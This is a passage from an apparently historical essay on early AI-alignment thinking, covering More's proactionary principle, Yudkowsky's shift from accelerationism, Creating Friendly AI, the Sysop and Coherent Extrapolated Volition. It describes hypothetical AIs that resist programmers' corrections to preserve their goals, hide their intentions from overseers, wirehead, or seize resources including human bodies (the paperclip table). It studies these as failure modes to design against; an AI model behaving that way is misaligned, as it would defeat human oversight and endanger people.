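| More certain threats come before less certain ones. | Lowers it |
| Irreversible or persistent effects come before transient ones. | Raises it |

Irreversible harm thus comes last on the list, in the same clause as certainty, and More did not explain what to do when the two conflict. Nor did he say what counts as a significant probability. If we multiply probability by severity, a 1% chance of killing six billion people amounts to 60 million expected deaths, which is a strong case for action. But a decision-maker who considered 1% insignificant would dismiss the risk without doing that calculation. The rule on intelligent life covers "human and other intelligent life", so it gives no preference to humans over intelligent machines, and Moravec could have accepted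 it.

More knew that milder forms of the precautionary principle apply only to serious or irreversible damage, but he rejected them too because he thought every version was biased against progress. He mostly discussed cases like pesticides, chlorine and genetically modified crops, where people can often notice a mistake, compensate the victims and change the rules. His method gives people a fair way to compare harms in such cases. He preferred "compensation and remediation" to prohibition, valued learning by acting, and wanted decision-makers to set a trigger for reviewing each decision later, but none of these would help after an extinction.

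One of More's rules does take some account of that, because it lets decision-makers discount a harm according to how well people could adapt to it. Nobody could adapt to extinction, so it would get no discount. But the rule applies only once a danger has been shown to be significantly probable, and people proposing restrictions on superintelligence would have to show this before anyone had built one.

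## Why did Yudkowsky change his mind?

Yudkowsky came to believe that superintelligence was dangerous, although he had started out less patient than More. In the late 1990s he wanted people to build one as fast as they could. By the end of 2002 he had concluded that the machine he had been proposing would have killed everyone and achieved nothing.

Yudkowsky described how he changed his mind in a series of blog essays in September 2008, which are a difficult source. He wrote them to teach a lesson, and in the collected edition, *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* (2017), they illustrate how irrational belief works. He calls his past selves "Eliezer1997" or "Eliezer2001". In *My Naturalistic Awakening* he admits that he can't stand reading his old writing, that people who were there had already corrected him once, and that he is unsure of the order of events and even of the years. However, many of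 his messages to the extropians list survive. They confirm much of his account but show a more gradual change, and one of the decisive ideas had come up on the list long before the date he remembered for it.

### Any superintelligence, by any method

In *Raised in Technophilia* (2008), Yudkowsky traces his early attitude toward technology to a book he read at nine, Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out*, which defended technology against predictions of famine and exhausted resources. He learned to see history as a struggle between scientists and the people who had opposed vaccination and steam engines, and he distrusted anyone who said that technology has risks as well as benefits. In 2008 he still thought there was a case for this distrust, and cited an estimate that slow drug approval in the United States prevented 5,000 casualties a year but caused at least 20,000. The comparison works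 for drugs because doctors stop prescribing a bad one after it harms some patients, but nobody could withdraw a hostile superintelligence in the same way.

On 31 December 1996, when he was 17, Yudkowsky summed up his plan for AIs on the list: "program 'em right, give 'em ethics instead of emotion, and let 'em loose." He then expected programmers to supply the ethics, but by September 1998 he no longer did. Michael Lorrey had suggested telling an AI to work out which option best served its own long-term rational interest, which he expected would also do the least harm to others. Yudkowsky replied that Lorrey was imposing his own moral prejudices, and that if the AI could not think of the rule by pure logic, the rule was a coercion. Later that day he added that programmers were not supposed to "tell" the AI anything.

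Yudkowsky described the design that went with this view in *Coding a Transhuman AI*, and later called it Eliezer1997's. The 1997 date is roughly right, since he said in September 2000 that he had written the relevant passage more than two years earlier. The machine could start with no goals and reason its way to interim ones, using the wager about whether anything matters. In February 1999 he told Bostrom that this reasoning would produce the same kind of result whatever goals a machine began with, and that he had derived this formally.

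In *Summary: Comparative AI disasters* (1999), Yudkowsky also argued that a goal which programmers simply add to a machine will fail the first time it is challenged. He thought they could make it last only by justifying it and spreading the justification through everything the machine knows. In another message that month, he called goals "entirely unnecessary" and said that this was why the superintelligences he envisioned would pay little attention to the ones they started with.

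If superintelligence is benign by default, it hardly matters who builds the first one or how. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* (2008), Yudkowsky recalls that from 1996 to 2000 he wanted any superintelligence as soon as possible. He was willing to try evolutionary programming, improvised rules and open-source development, preferably all at once in a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

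His first serious worry was about nanotechnology. In 1997 or 1998, by his recollection, other enthusiasts argued that people could easily defend themselves against hostile nanomachines, perhaps behind walls of diamond. He pointed out that diamond cannot withstand a nuclear weapon and that attack had been easier than defence since 1945. During this debate he first noticed that technology might destroy all intelligent life from Earth, not only individual lives.

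He responded by deciding to build AI before anyone built the nanomachines. He had already been planning to build AI as fast as possible, so only his reason changed. In a message of December 1998, he argued that every year of delay added to the danger, which fits the date he gives. His new reason also helps explain why he founded an institute. According to *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, SIAI at first intended to build an AI itself because its founders thought only a superintelligence could deal with nanotechnology in time.

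### What if nothing is right?

In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008), Yudkowsky reconstructs how he used the wager to dismiss anyone who said that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity. He reasoned that the critic meant either that wiping out humanity was right, which the critic had no grounds to say, or that nothing was right, in which case building the machine could not be wrong.

*That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008) describes how Yudkowsky began to doubt. In 2000 it occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life had no meaning. His answer was that if nothing is right, then respecting people's preferences isn't right either. But people already have those preferences, whatever the truth about morality, and so have a reason to oppose his project and support another that would respect their wishes. The resulting conflict over the Singularity would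 do harm in the case he cared about, where life does have meaning.

Yudkowsky was thinking of Brian Atkins, who was funding SIAI and would probably rather not die even in a meaningless universe. He felt that someone who helps you out of altruism should not have reason to regret it. So he began to ask what goal programmers could give an AI to fall back on if superintelligences turned out not to derive their motives from logic.

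A little algebra shows what the wager had left out. It gave each option an expected value of *p* × V, where *p* is the probability that something objectively matters and V is what the option is worth if so. Suppose we also count W, how much the people affected want the outcome, in case nothing objectively matters. The expected value becomes

*p* × V + (1 − *p*) × W.

If two AI designs are equally good at finding the true morality, V is the same for both. If only one of them would spare people in a universe without a true morality, that one has the higher W and is the better design whenever *p* is less than 1. A fallback goal is therefore worth having as long as it doesn't interfere with the search for the true morality. Yudkowsky did not put it this way in the essay; he reached the same result by thinking about conflict and honesty.

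Yudkowsky and Bostrom had disagreed about that condition. In February 1999 Bostrom had proposed starting a superintelligence with respect for human rights, partly as protection in case there was no objective morality. Yudkowsky remembers having nearly the same idea in 2000, but *That Tiny Note of Discord* does not mention Bostrom. Yudkowsky may have forgotten the proposal or reached the idea in a different way. In 1999 he had objected mainly that such a goal might make the machine unstable.

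By September 2000 Yudkowsky had dropped the objection. He wrote on the list that "*unlike* my position of two years earlier" he now believed programmers could give an AI default goals in case there was no meaning of life. He still expected interim goals to appear by themselves, but thought programmers who knew this could allow for them. The messages confirm his date for the fallback goal. They also show that he had changed his mind partly because of a new opinion about what would make software stable, a cause he later left out.

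Yudkowsky had taken an earlier step by the time he replied to Fabulich in March 1999. He had stopped basing interim goals on an objective morality and had rewritten his AI Prime Directive, but he did not conclude that the machine might therefore settle on something terrible for people.

### Friendliness as insurance

That same September, in *Frontiers of Friendly AI* (2000), Yudkowsky posed some problems to the list. In one, an AI tries to preserve goals that its programmers got wrong, and realises that it can succeed only by hiding this from them. Yudkowsky asked how the programmers could find out. He wanted an answer built into the design or the programming method, and ruled out improvised patches. Nineteen months earlier, he had said that a superintelligence would pay little attention to its starting goals.

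In 2001 he published *Creating Friendly AI*, which describes a design for a benevolent AI. He says in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* that he still held his earlier view at the time, and thought of Friendly AI as a contingency plan for the unlikely event that life was meaningless. He reasoned that it was safer to choose a design known to be friendly than one that might not be. He had not decided whether there could really be a superintelligence that would turn everything it could reach into paperclips.

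Having a contingency plan made it easier for him to doubt, because being wrong would no longer mean the end of the world. He could admit a 10% chance that he was mistaken, and later 20%. In 2008 he regretted changing his mind so slowly, because each small adjustment had let him repair the arguments for what he was already doing. He gave up a 1999 plan for a huge open-source AI project, but he still expected SIAI to start programming as soon as it had the money, and he kept repeating arguments against relinquishment like those More had used against Joy. Even a 10% chance should have made him less eager to hurry, because if he was mistaken, people's survival would depend entirely on a fallback goal that he had only just begun to design.

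### The optimization process

According to *My Naturalistic Awakening*, the last step came from a science fiction story he was trying to write. In 2002 he had been working on a paper about how natural selection produced human intelligence, and he thought of them as opposites because natural selection is blind and human intelligence can look ahead. Emil Gilliam, who read the draft, asked whether his plans for AI stayed too close to the human mind. Yudkowsky answered that a completely alien mind would probably be too hard for people to build, because they would not understand it.

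The story involved a physical effect that forces a particular outcome to happen. If the effect guarantees that a letter arrives, it also guarantees that someone wrote and posted the letter. The device does not think or want anything. Yudkowsky compared this imaginary device with human intelligence and natural selection, and described all three as optimization processes, meaning processes that squeeze the future into a narrow region of what is possible. Natural selection fits the definition because it produces eyes and wings, arrangements of matter that would almost never come about by chance.

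This undermined his belief that a mind would correct its own goals. People who hear that a machine has a goal tend to imagine a person who might reflect, consult their conscience and choose a better goal. Nobody expects that of a device that merely forces letters to arrive. Yudkowsky then pictured an AI as a similar device. Information comes in through the senses and instructions go out to the motors. Between them are a model, which predicts the result of each possible action, and a utility function, which scores each result. The system takes the action with the highest score.

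Suppose the utility function counts paperclips, and the model makes the following predictions:

| Action | Paperclips | What happens to people |
|---|---|---|
| Keep running the factory | 1 million | They live as before. |
| Turn the whole town into factories | 1 billion | They die, and almost everyone would call it an atrocity. |
| Replace the goal with concern for people | 500,000 | They live better than before. |

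The system chooses to turn the town into factories. Its knowledge of people and their morality is in the last column, which the utility function doesn't use. A more intelligent machine would predict better and find more effective actions, but it would still compare the numbers in the paperclip column. It could change its own goal, but that action scores badly by its present goal. If programmers put in a different function, the machine would pursue a different outcome with the same skill. Bostrom later argued this in general terms with his orthogonality thesis.

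Yudkowsky then asked what his 1997 design would really have done, so far as it was coherent enough to do anything. He concluded that it would have turned its future light cone, all the space and time it could ever affect, into "generic tools", meaning computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use.

One reader complained under the essay that Yudkowsky had not explained how the new idea led to this prediction. The missing steps are probably these. The machine starts out assuming only that something may be worth doing. Computers, energy and raw materials would help with almost anything, so it collects them while it tries to find out what is worth doing. To stop collecting and start using them, it would have to recognise the right answer. The design had no test for that, because Yudkowsky expected the right answer to compel any mind that understood it. If no answer can do this,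 the machine keeps collecting raw materials for ever, including our atoms.

Yudkowsky had accepted in 1998 that a superintelligence might kill everyone for their atoms, but he had assumed it would do so only if this served the true good. He now foresaw an outcome in which people would die and nobody, human or machine, would gain anything.

### When did it happen?

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) dates this realisation to late 2002. A reader of *My Naturalistic Awakening* remembered the change as having mostly happened about a year earlier, and recalled intense relief when *Creating Friendly AI* came out. He and the reader may be remembering different events. Yudkowsky had been taking unfriendly AI seriously since 2000, as his problem about the hidden goal shows, but in that problem the AI kept its original goals because the programmers had made a bad mistake. By his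 account, he did not see until late 2002 that any optimizer would keep the goal it had, and that his own design would have been fatal even if it had worked as intended.

He says that he then stopped planning to write code and admitted that he didn't know how to build the machine safely. Until then he had compared himself with his rivals and reasoned that a careful project should hurry in case a careless one finished first. Now he thought that even the best project could kill everyone, because the difficulty of the problem doesn't depend on how good the competitors are. He concluded that the only safe rule for someone as ignorant as he had been was not to proceed until he knew that it was safe.

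Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, thought this risky. He commented that people who try to make an AI friendly without a concrete design will probably miss important things, and that the first powerful AI will probably arrive before they finish. Yudkowsky replied that friendliness is not a module to add later. He saw it as the same problem as building an AI, but with much of the range of possible designs ruled out as unstable. Legg answered that a small group attempting a harder problem with fewer methods was unlikely to finish first. He was right that one group's caution does not slow the others, but a group gains nothing by finishing first with a design that would kill everyone.

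Yudkowsky also did not abandon AI altogether. Another commenter found a message of 9 December 2002 in which Yudkowsky said he would like research organisations to work on enhancing human intelligence, and would give them his ideas if someone offered at least $100 million a year. He added that SIAI would keep to AI because nobody was paying enough attention. The commenter could not tell whether Yudkowsky wrote this before or after his realisation.

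### Does every mind maximise something?

Roko, a commenter on *My Naturalistic Awakening*, objected that not every mind is an optimization process of this kind, and that his own was not. He accepted that a system which maximises a fixed utility function will not knowingly change it, but he had seen no evidence that minds which rewrite themselves tend to become such systems. He also warned against building a utility maximiser merely because the mathematics is simple, since human values might not fit it.

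Roko gave the example of a program that switches forever between two states, A and B. No scores for the two states explain this behaviour, because the program should stay in whichever state scores higher. Legg proposed giving a score of 1 to the whole history in which A and B alternate, and 0 to every other history. Roko replied that such a score can be constructed for any behaviour. A machine that abandons its goals whenever someone gives it a good argument also maximises a score of this sort, so we could not tell from the claim that every mind maximises utility whether minds keep their goals.

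Someone else pointed out that preferences can be circular. If a mind prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no utility function can represent its preferences, because the function would have to score A above B, B above C and C above A.

Yudkowsky granted most of this but stood by the insight. He agreed that not all minds are good optimizers and said he did not regard humans as utility maximizers. He also mentioned an aim he had found hard to express as a utility function, preserving people's self-determination.

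His reply refutes his 1998 view that any sufficiently advanced mind would find the right goals, because one possible mind that never would is a counterexample. But it doesn't show that the AIs people build will resemble the diagram. Another reader expected the first ones to be a mass of improvised parts that would also improvise when they changed themselves. Omohundro (2008) argued that his conclusions about self-improving systems hold for neural networks, genetic algorithms and every other architecture, as long as the system is powerful enough. But he defined an AI as a system that has goals and acts to achieve them, so his argument doesn't answer someone who doubts that advanced minds must have fixed goals. A later critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, still attributed this assumption to SIAI, listing among its beliefs that a general AI will probably have a utility function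 and try to maximise it.

### What a change of mind can show

Yudkowsky's story is persuasive partly because he argued against his own interest. He had publicly defended the earlier view for years, and he gave up the status that comes with being ready to write code. That is a good reason to think he was sincere, but it doesn't show that he was right, since he was also sincere when he held the earlier view in 1998.

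A commenter named Cormac asked Yudkowsky how much his past failures had lowered his confidence in his current thinking. The 2022 post made a similar point at length, citing the track record of his early forecasts as a reason not to defer to his estimates of AI risk. Reflecting on the discussion, its author later wrote that a second version should either drop the overall claim about how much to defer or defend it more explicitly. A record of confident mistakes is relevant to anyone who believes a claim because Yudkowsky makes it. It matters much less for an argument that readers can check themselves, such as the one about the utility function.

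*Real meaning of life has been found*, written by an admirer who prefers Yudkowsky's earlier view, says that he discovered the truth in 1999 and later rejected it because of irrational beliefs. The order of his opinions doesn't show which was right, since people abandon true beliefs as well as false ones.

Yudkowsky's change of mind is weak evidence for moral convergence. He did think hard about what to pursue, find a flaw and change his aims, much as he had once expected a superintelligence to do. By his own account, though, he took the flaw seriously because he did not want to deceive Brian Atkins or fight other people over the Singularity. He had those motives before he began to reason, and a machine without them could follow every step of the argument without changing what it did.

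## What was Friendly AI, and why did it say benevolence must be designed?

Yudkowsky wrote his longest work on the subject while he was still changing his mind. In September 2000 he planned a short supplement to *Coding a Transhuman AI*. In April 2001 he told the extropians list that the supplement had taken eight months and was more than twice as long as the rest of the work (Yudkowsky, 2001, *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*). SIAI published version 1.0 as *Creating Friendly AI* on 15 June.

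In *Creating Friendly AI* he used the term for AI systems that benefit people and don't harm them. The term covered every AI able to make plans in the real world, including those far more intelligent than their makers. That rules out any safeguard that works only while the machine is weak or misinformed. He compared the task to building a toll bridge. A cautious accountant assumes that half the expected number of drivers will come, but a cautious engineer assumes ten times as many, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. Like the engineer, the designers of a Friendly AI should assume that it will become superintelligent within weeks or hours, that it will control its own nanotechnology, that it could hide its thoughts from them, and that they have made basic philosophical mistakes.

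If those assumptions hold, nobody can punish the machine, bargain with it as an equal or repair it later, so people's safety depends on its goals. Yudkowsky also thought a very fast takeoff was most likely. Someone who expects a slow takeoff, as Hanson did, has less need for a Friendly design but no reason to reject it, because a design that can handle a fast takeoff can also handle a slow one.

### Why an AI would not hit back

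If someone punches you in the nose, your blood races and your hands form fists before you think. Yudkowsky thought a young AI might instead notice that a fist had hit its nose and decide not to stand there next time. If it knew a little about people, it could work out that the attacker had meant to damage it and ask him to stop wanting that. To think of hitting back on its own, it would have to understand that people attack less often when they expect retaliation, which Yudkowsky thought would take genius in a mind that started from nothing.

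A real AI would have read about revenge, but knowing that people retaliate, or even that retaliation sometimes works, is different from wanting to retaliate. People kept telling Yudkowsky that an AI would turn a useful habit into an instinct because instincts are faster. He answered that humans need instincts because their neurons fire only about 200 times a second, too slowly to work out the reasons for retaliating in the middle of a fight. A computer that performs two billion steps a second has time to work them out. An instinct for revenge would save it perhaps a millisecond, and would sometimes make it retaliate when doing so harmed its existing goals.

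Yudkowsky explained selfishness in the same way. Natural selection works mainly on individuals, so evolved minds have goals that centre on themselves. An AI could care about the people around it without counting itself among the things that matter. It would have no selfishness to suppress, because nobody had built any in. Resentment has a similar history, since status in our ancestors' tribes helped to decide who got food and mates. If a technophobe pulls a gigabyte of memory out of the computer that controls a city's traffic, the computer will register that it has less memory than it needs to predict congestion, but it won't feel insulted. Yudkowsky guaranteed that an AI would not make a speech comparing us to the dinosaurs, though he accepted that it might try to exterminate humanity.

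The same argument that an AI won't be malicious by default implies that it won't be kind by default either. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction to SIAI's theory, compares complex human traits to pepperoni pizzas, which don't grow on palm trees. People who assume that an AI will have our better instincts won't try to build them in. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a traffic computer's only goals are to reduce congestion and get drivers to their destinations on time. It might start running over pedestrians to increase speeds, because it has no goal of keeping them safe.

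Yudkowsky also did not expect people to win an AI's lasting loyalty by treating it well. Its makers would have to design a friendship that would last after the AI stopped needing them. He saw no reason why friendship conditional on our good behaviour should be easier to design than unconditional friendship, and he thought it riskier. An AI that only returned its makers' kindness might give us 1% of the galaxy and keep the rest.

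All this is a good reason not to expect human emotions to turn up in a program by accident. It is a weaker argument about language models, which could pick up either generosity or spite from human writing. A machine can also do hostile things for unemotional reasons. Yudkowsky listed "convergent subgoals" that help with a wide range of goals, such as self-improvement and turning all the matter in the solar system, including human bodies, into computers. He did not think they ruled out a Friendly AI, because a subgoal has no value to an AI if it defeats the goal it is meant to serve. But this protects people only if the AI has the right goal.

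### Supergoals and subgoals

The design starts from the difference between a supergoal, which an AI pursues for its own sake, and a subgoal, which it pursues only as a means. You open the car door to get into the car, get in to drive to work, and go to work to earn money. If you lose your keys, you take the train, and the car door no longer matters.

In a well-built system, value passes from ends to means in proportion to how likely the means are to work. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI values outcome A at 14.81 points. An event with an 83% chance of leading to A is then worth 0.83 × 14.81, or 12.29. If circumstances change and the value of A drops to 10.06, the value of the event falls to 8.35. If the event no longer leads to A, it is worth nothing.

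Yudkowsky wanted Friendliness to be the only supergoal. The AI would improve itself or solve equations because it expected this to help people. It would not need a rule that people come before equations, since solving an equation would have no value if it harmed them. If programmers wanted the AI to spend enough time on self-improvement, he told them to explain to it that a more capable Friendly AI could do more good later, rather than make self-improvement a separate supergoal.

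He used the name "subgoal stomp" for cases where a subgoal overrides the supergoal it should serve. For example, someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture connected with prime numbers, and it converts the solar system into computers to do so, killing everyone. This can happen because the AI doesn't look far enough ahead, or because its programmers made the solution a supergoal when to them it was only a subgoal. They wanted someone to be alive to hear the answer, and they didn't want it badly enough to kill six billion people, but they never conveyed this to the AI.

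Yudkowsky was less worried about short-sightedness. He thought a simple check, such as how many grams of matter a plan would affect, could trigger more careful thought by the AI. He also expected programmers to see many small blunders in the laboratory before a catastrophic one. But he described a case without such warnings, in which an immature AI makes an innocent error that wrecks its goals, nobody notices, and the effects appear only when the AI is clever enough to conceal them. His own rule about bridges requires designers to plan for that case.

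### Goals as guesses about what the programmers meant

An orderly goal system can still have the wrong supergoal. Yudkowsky therefore thought it less important to give an AI the correct list of values than to build one that wants to learn them. Any researcher who builds a general AI has to make it able to learn, so he considered making it want to learn values the problem unique to Friendly AI.

An AI with fixed goals would resist learning better ones, for the same reason that a paperclip maximiser keeps its goal. *What is Friendly AI?* describes a car factory AI whose supergoal is to paint cars green. When the factory switches to red, the AI resists the new goal. It would also resist being made less certain of its goals, so programmers have to build in the uncertainty before the AI can stop them.

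Yudkowsky's remedy has the forbidding name of external reference semantics. The AI treats its description of Friendliness as a hypothesis about something outside itself, just as its beliefs about the sky are hypotheses about the sky. He compared three ways in which an AI could understand its goal:

| What the AI tries to achieve | Result |
|---|---|
| Whatever its memory holds under "Friendliness" | It can succeed by replacing the entry with something easier. |
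| One exact description, which it considers correct by definition | It resists all changes, including its programmers' corrections. |
| The thing that its current description approximates | It welcomes corrections and gains nothing by tampering with the entry. |

Replacing the entry is a form of wireheading. The word alludes to experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains through a wire. Yudkowsky used it for an AI that values a sign of success instead of success itself. Some people thought this was inevitable because, in their view, whatever part of the program registers success must be the machine's real goal. He asked why the machine would stop there rather than go on to value the mere belief that it had registered success. His main answer was that an AI judges possible futures by its present goals. If those goals concern the world, the AI would regard a future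 in which its success counter rises without real success as a malfunction to prevent.

If the AI's goal is something outside itself, what the programmers say becomes evidence about it. In one calculation, the AI starts out 90% confident that some action is Friendly. It expects its programmers to object to 90% of unfriendly actions, and to only one Friendly action in 10,000. If they object, the probability that the action is unfriendly rises from 10% to

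0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.0001) = 99.9%.

One sentence from the programmers is enough, mainly because the AI expects false alarms to be so rare.

An invented case shows how uncertainty can change what a machine does. An AI thinks it 90% likely that its programmers meant "maximise reported happiness" and 10% likely that they meant "protect real welfare". It can drug everyone, provide ordinary care, or ask what they meant and then do whatever is best given the answer. Asking loses 2 points because it takes time.

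| Option | Score if they meant reported happiness | Score if they meant real welfare | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug everyone | 10 | −1000 | −91 |
| Provide ordinary care | 5 | 10 | 5.5 |
| Ask first | 8 | 8 | 8 |

A machine that was certain of the first goal would drug everyone, since 10 is the highest score in that column. The uncertain machine calculates that drugging everyone has an expected score of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1000 = −91, so it asks instead. It would drug everyone only if it were more than 99.8% sure that they meant reported happiness.

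Yudkowsky warned that attaching probabilities to goals is not enough. A machine could instead care about both things, with nine parts of its concern for reported happiness and one for welfare. It would give the drugs −91 and ordinary care 5.5, as before. But no answer from the programmers would change what it cares about, so it would provide ordinary care whatever they said, and it would lose 2 points by asking. It therefore wouldn't ask, and it would have no reason to let anyone adjust the proportions. A machine is uncertain about its goal only if it treats what people tell it as information about something that was true before they spoke.

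The scores also need a common scale. If we divide every welfare score by a thousand, drugging everyone has an expected score of 8.9 and asking has one of about 7.2, so the machine chooses to drug everyone, even though each goal still ranks the options in the same order. The machine can't work out from probabilities how to weigh a disaster by one standard against a success by another. Philosophers have proposed several ways of setting the scale but have not agreed on one.

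An AI also needs a reason to trust its programmers, and at first its only reason is that they told it to. Yudkowsky admitted that this is circular. The AI can test their reliability by counting how often their statements prove true. But if it reads about human nature and concludes there is a 0.2% chance its programmers are deluded about their own reliability, nothing they say can raise its trust in them above 99.8%. If it catches them in a deliberate lie, it may have to doubt nearly everything they taught it, including its methods for detecting lies. So Yudkowsky told programmers never to exaggerate to an AI, even to make it safer.

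### Tracing goals to their causes

An AI that learns about Friendliness from its programmers will eventually look into where they learned it. Yudkowsky called the causes of a person's moral conclusions "shapers." They include explicit principles, such as the equal worth of all people, and habits of thought, such as expecting a reason for every exception. Suppose someone proposes that an AI should give only half weight to the wishes of people whose surnames begin with P. You would refuse. An AI that understood your reasons, rather than just recording your refusal, could also reject the same proposal about Q.

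A Friendly AI could also correct its programmers' mistakes. Yudkowsky imagined a planet where people fight bitterly over which side of the road to drive on, although both parties ultimately want fewer accidents. Suppose a programmer there tells an AI that cars belong on the left because he believes that's safer. If accident figures show that the right is safer, an AI that knows his reasons can keep his concern for life, drop his factual error and have cars drive on the right.

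When programmers are sure that something is wrong but can't fully explain why, they can mark it with what Yudkowsky called an anchor. If the argument they gave later turns out to be wrong, the AI keeps the prohibition and looks for the reason behind it. The whole arrangement is called shaper/anchor semantics.

Causal validity semantics, which Yudkowsky had listed in April as "causal rewrite semantics", makes the AI examine how it came to have its goals. *What is Friendly AI?* gives the example of an AI whose only reason for believing that the sky is blue is that a programmer said so. When the programmer adds that the sky is purple at night, the AI changes its belief, because it has no other grounds for the old one. Similarly, an AI may know that the only reason it has a goal is that somebody tried to express an intention. If the goal actually came from a programmer's mistake or a hardware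 fault, the AI can treat it as an error and need not defend it.

Yudkowsky used comic dialogues to show how the designs differ. A programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and it prepares to turn the universe into copies of him. He says he meant something else. An AI with fixed goals sees no reason to care. An AI that wants to maximise his satisfaction with its goals offers to rewire his brain. An AI with causal validity semantics gladly accepts the correction, but it has already transformed the Midwest. In the final version, the AI also has better external reference semantics and some practice with such mistakes, and it checks with him first.

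Some of Yudkowsky's earlier faith in moral convergence survives in this part of the design. He thought that if two people each taught an AI, and both explicitly wanted a morality that did not depend on the teacher, the two AIs would quite probably end up identical. He reasoned that people who justify themselves to strangers appeal to principles the strangers share. In his view, humans could evolve fair-minded principles because they also evolved a talent for rationalising their way around them, and an AI could learn the principles without the talent. This is more modest than his 1998 claim, because it concerns minds that learn from humans. But he had not tested it, and people who share principles and argue carefully still disagree about abortion and the treatment of animals. Some of them may be rationalising, but it is far from obvious that they would all agree if they stopped.

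### Rules that a young AI should not break

Yudkowsky also wanted a young AI to have a few rules without exceptions, which he called ethical injunctions. They suit cases in which the AI is more likely to break the rule by mistake than for a good reason. His main example was never to hide anything from the programmers. Suppose a young AI sometimes concludes that it should hide something, and is right one time in a hundred. Hiding things would then do more good than harm only if the average benefit when it was right were more than 99 times the average harm when it was wrong.

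A superintelligence might have good reasons to keep a secret, so it should eventually be able to drop the rule against secrecy. But a young AI that judges itself clever enough to do so has probably malfunctioned, like a person who feels too altruistic to be corrupted by power. Yudkowsky suggested letting the rule lapse once the AI was well beyond human intelligence. He thought this was probably safe because an AI, unlike a human, would not be tempted to overestimate itself to escape an inconvenient rule. He conceded that an AI whose goals had already gone wrong might not care about the rule at all. The rule was mainly meant to let a sound AI help its programmers guard against a future version of itself that had gone wrong.

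None of this existed as a working program. Yudkowsky warned that his diagrams of goals resembled an AI's thoughts about as closely as a flowchart resembles a programmer's mind. Even so, *What is Friendly AI?* estimated that making an AI Friendly would take little effort compared with creating the AI. By the end of 2002, Yudkowsky had concluded that he did not know how to make an AI Friendly.

### The Sysop

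Yudkowsky expected the first self-improving superintelligence to have nearly absolute physical power, at least potentially. In the Sysop scenario, a Friendly one would create or become an operating system for all the matter in human space. ("Sysop" is short for system operator, the person who runs a shared computer.) Each person would have their own region. Killing, harming or altering someone without their permission would be as impossible as breaking a law of physics, but people could otherwise do as they liked.

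The scenario follows from what Yudkowsky called volition-based Friendliness, his working answer to what a Friendly AI should value. The AI tries to prevent involuntary pain, death and alteration, and to fulfil people's requests. On this view, death is bad only for those who don't want to die. He admitted that nobody could be sure ethics comes down to volition.

Volition also leaves hard cases unsettled. Yudkowsky quoted a passage from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which the citizens of a computerised society have absolute protection from interference. A citizen who goes mad can spend tens of thousands of years in confusion and pain, with a mind too damaged to authorise help. Yudkowsky added notes asking how the society defined consent and why such a citizen had not authorised help in advance, questions a Sysop would need to answer before it enforced anything.

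Some people told Yudkowsky that no truly friendly being would acquire so much power. He replied that they were thinking of humans, who evolved to abuse power, and that a being could have absolute power without using it to dominate anyone. That is possible, but the people living under a Sysop would have little protection if he was wrong. He called the scenario a side issue that had no direct bearing on what the AI should value. He discussed it because imagining an AI with extreme power makes it clearer which qualities the AI would need.

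### Bostrom's paperclips

Bostrom made a shorter case for designed benevolence in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). In his now-famous example, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips turns the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. Bostrom chose a trivial goal to illustrate the view he later called the orthogonality thesis, not to forecast that somebody would build this machine.

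Bostrom recommended philanthropy as the top goal, and expected a superintelligence that started out friendly to stay friendly, just as the paperclip machine keeps its own goal. But if programmers define philanthropy slightly wrongly, a machine that is certain of the definition will preserve the error too. External reference semantics was meant to solve this problem. Bostrom knew that well-meaning builders might get the goals wrong, and he also worried about builders who would make the machine serve only a select group.

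He still concluded that the overall risk would probably be lowest if people built superintelligence as soon as they could, with great care, because it could help them deal with nanotechnology and other dangers. In 1998 he had been willing to postpone the Singularity by a year for a much better chance of survival. The two positions are compatible as long as hurrying doesn't make the builders less careful.

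### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky revised his account of what a Friendly AI should aim at. His earlier account, volition-based Friendliness, had relied heavily on what people ask for, and people often ask for the wrong thing because they are misinformed. He gave the example of someone who has to choose between two boxes and wants the diamond that is in box B. If they wrongly believe it is in box A, they will choose A, but in an obvious sense they want B.

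Under the new plan, an AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. This is their extrapolated volition. The AI would do this for all of humanity and act on the wishes that cohere, meaning those that a great many of the extrapolated people share strongly and few oppose. It would hold back where people's wishes conflicted or it could not predict them with confidence. Yudkowsky also wanted it to require less agreement to prevent something than to do something.

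Two religious communities might each want the AI to suppress the other. If their hostility depends on false beliefs about each other, it may disappear in the extrapolation, and both may prefer peace. If they would remain hostile even with full knowledge, their wishes conflict, and the AI has no mandate from them to suppress either.

Yudkowsky wanted to leave room for moral growth. A superintelligence that enforced the standards of ancient Athens might have preserved slavery forever, and we have little reason to think that our own standards are final. He also didn't want the programmers to impose their preferences on everyone else, or other people to have a reason to fight over who programmed the machine. He had already worried in 2000 about conflict over the Singularity. He meant the extrapolation only as a starting point. If extrapolated humanity wanted a different arrangement, the AI would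 replace the extrapolation with that arrangement.

The plan may not give a definite answer. Fully informed people might still disagree about most things, so the AI might find little to act on. The result could also depend on the order in which the AI imagines people learning facts, since hearing the case for a religion before the case against it may lead someone to different beliefs than hearing them in reverse. To predict billions of people accurately, the AI might have to simulate them in such detail that the simulations could suffer. Coherent Extrapolated Volition replaced the values in the 2001 design, but programmers would still have to make an AI whose goal was to carry out the extrapolation and that kept this goal as it rewrote itself.

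### Goal uncertainty since 2001

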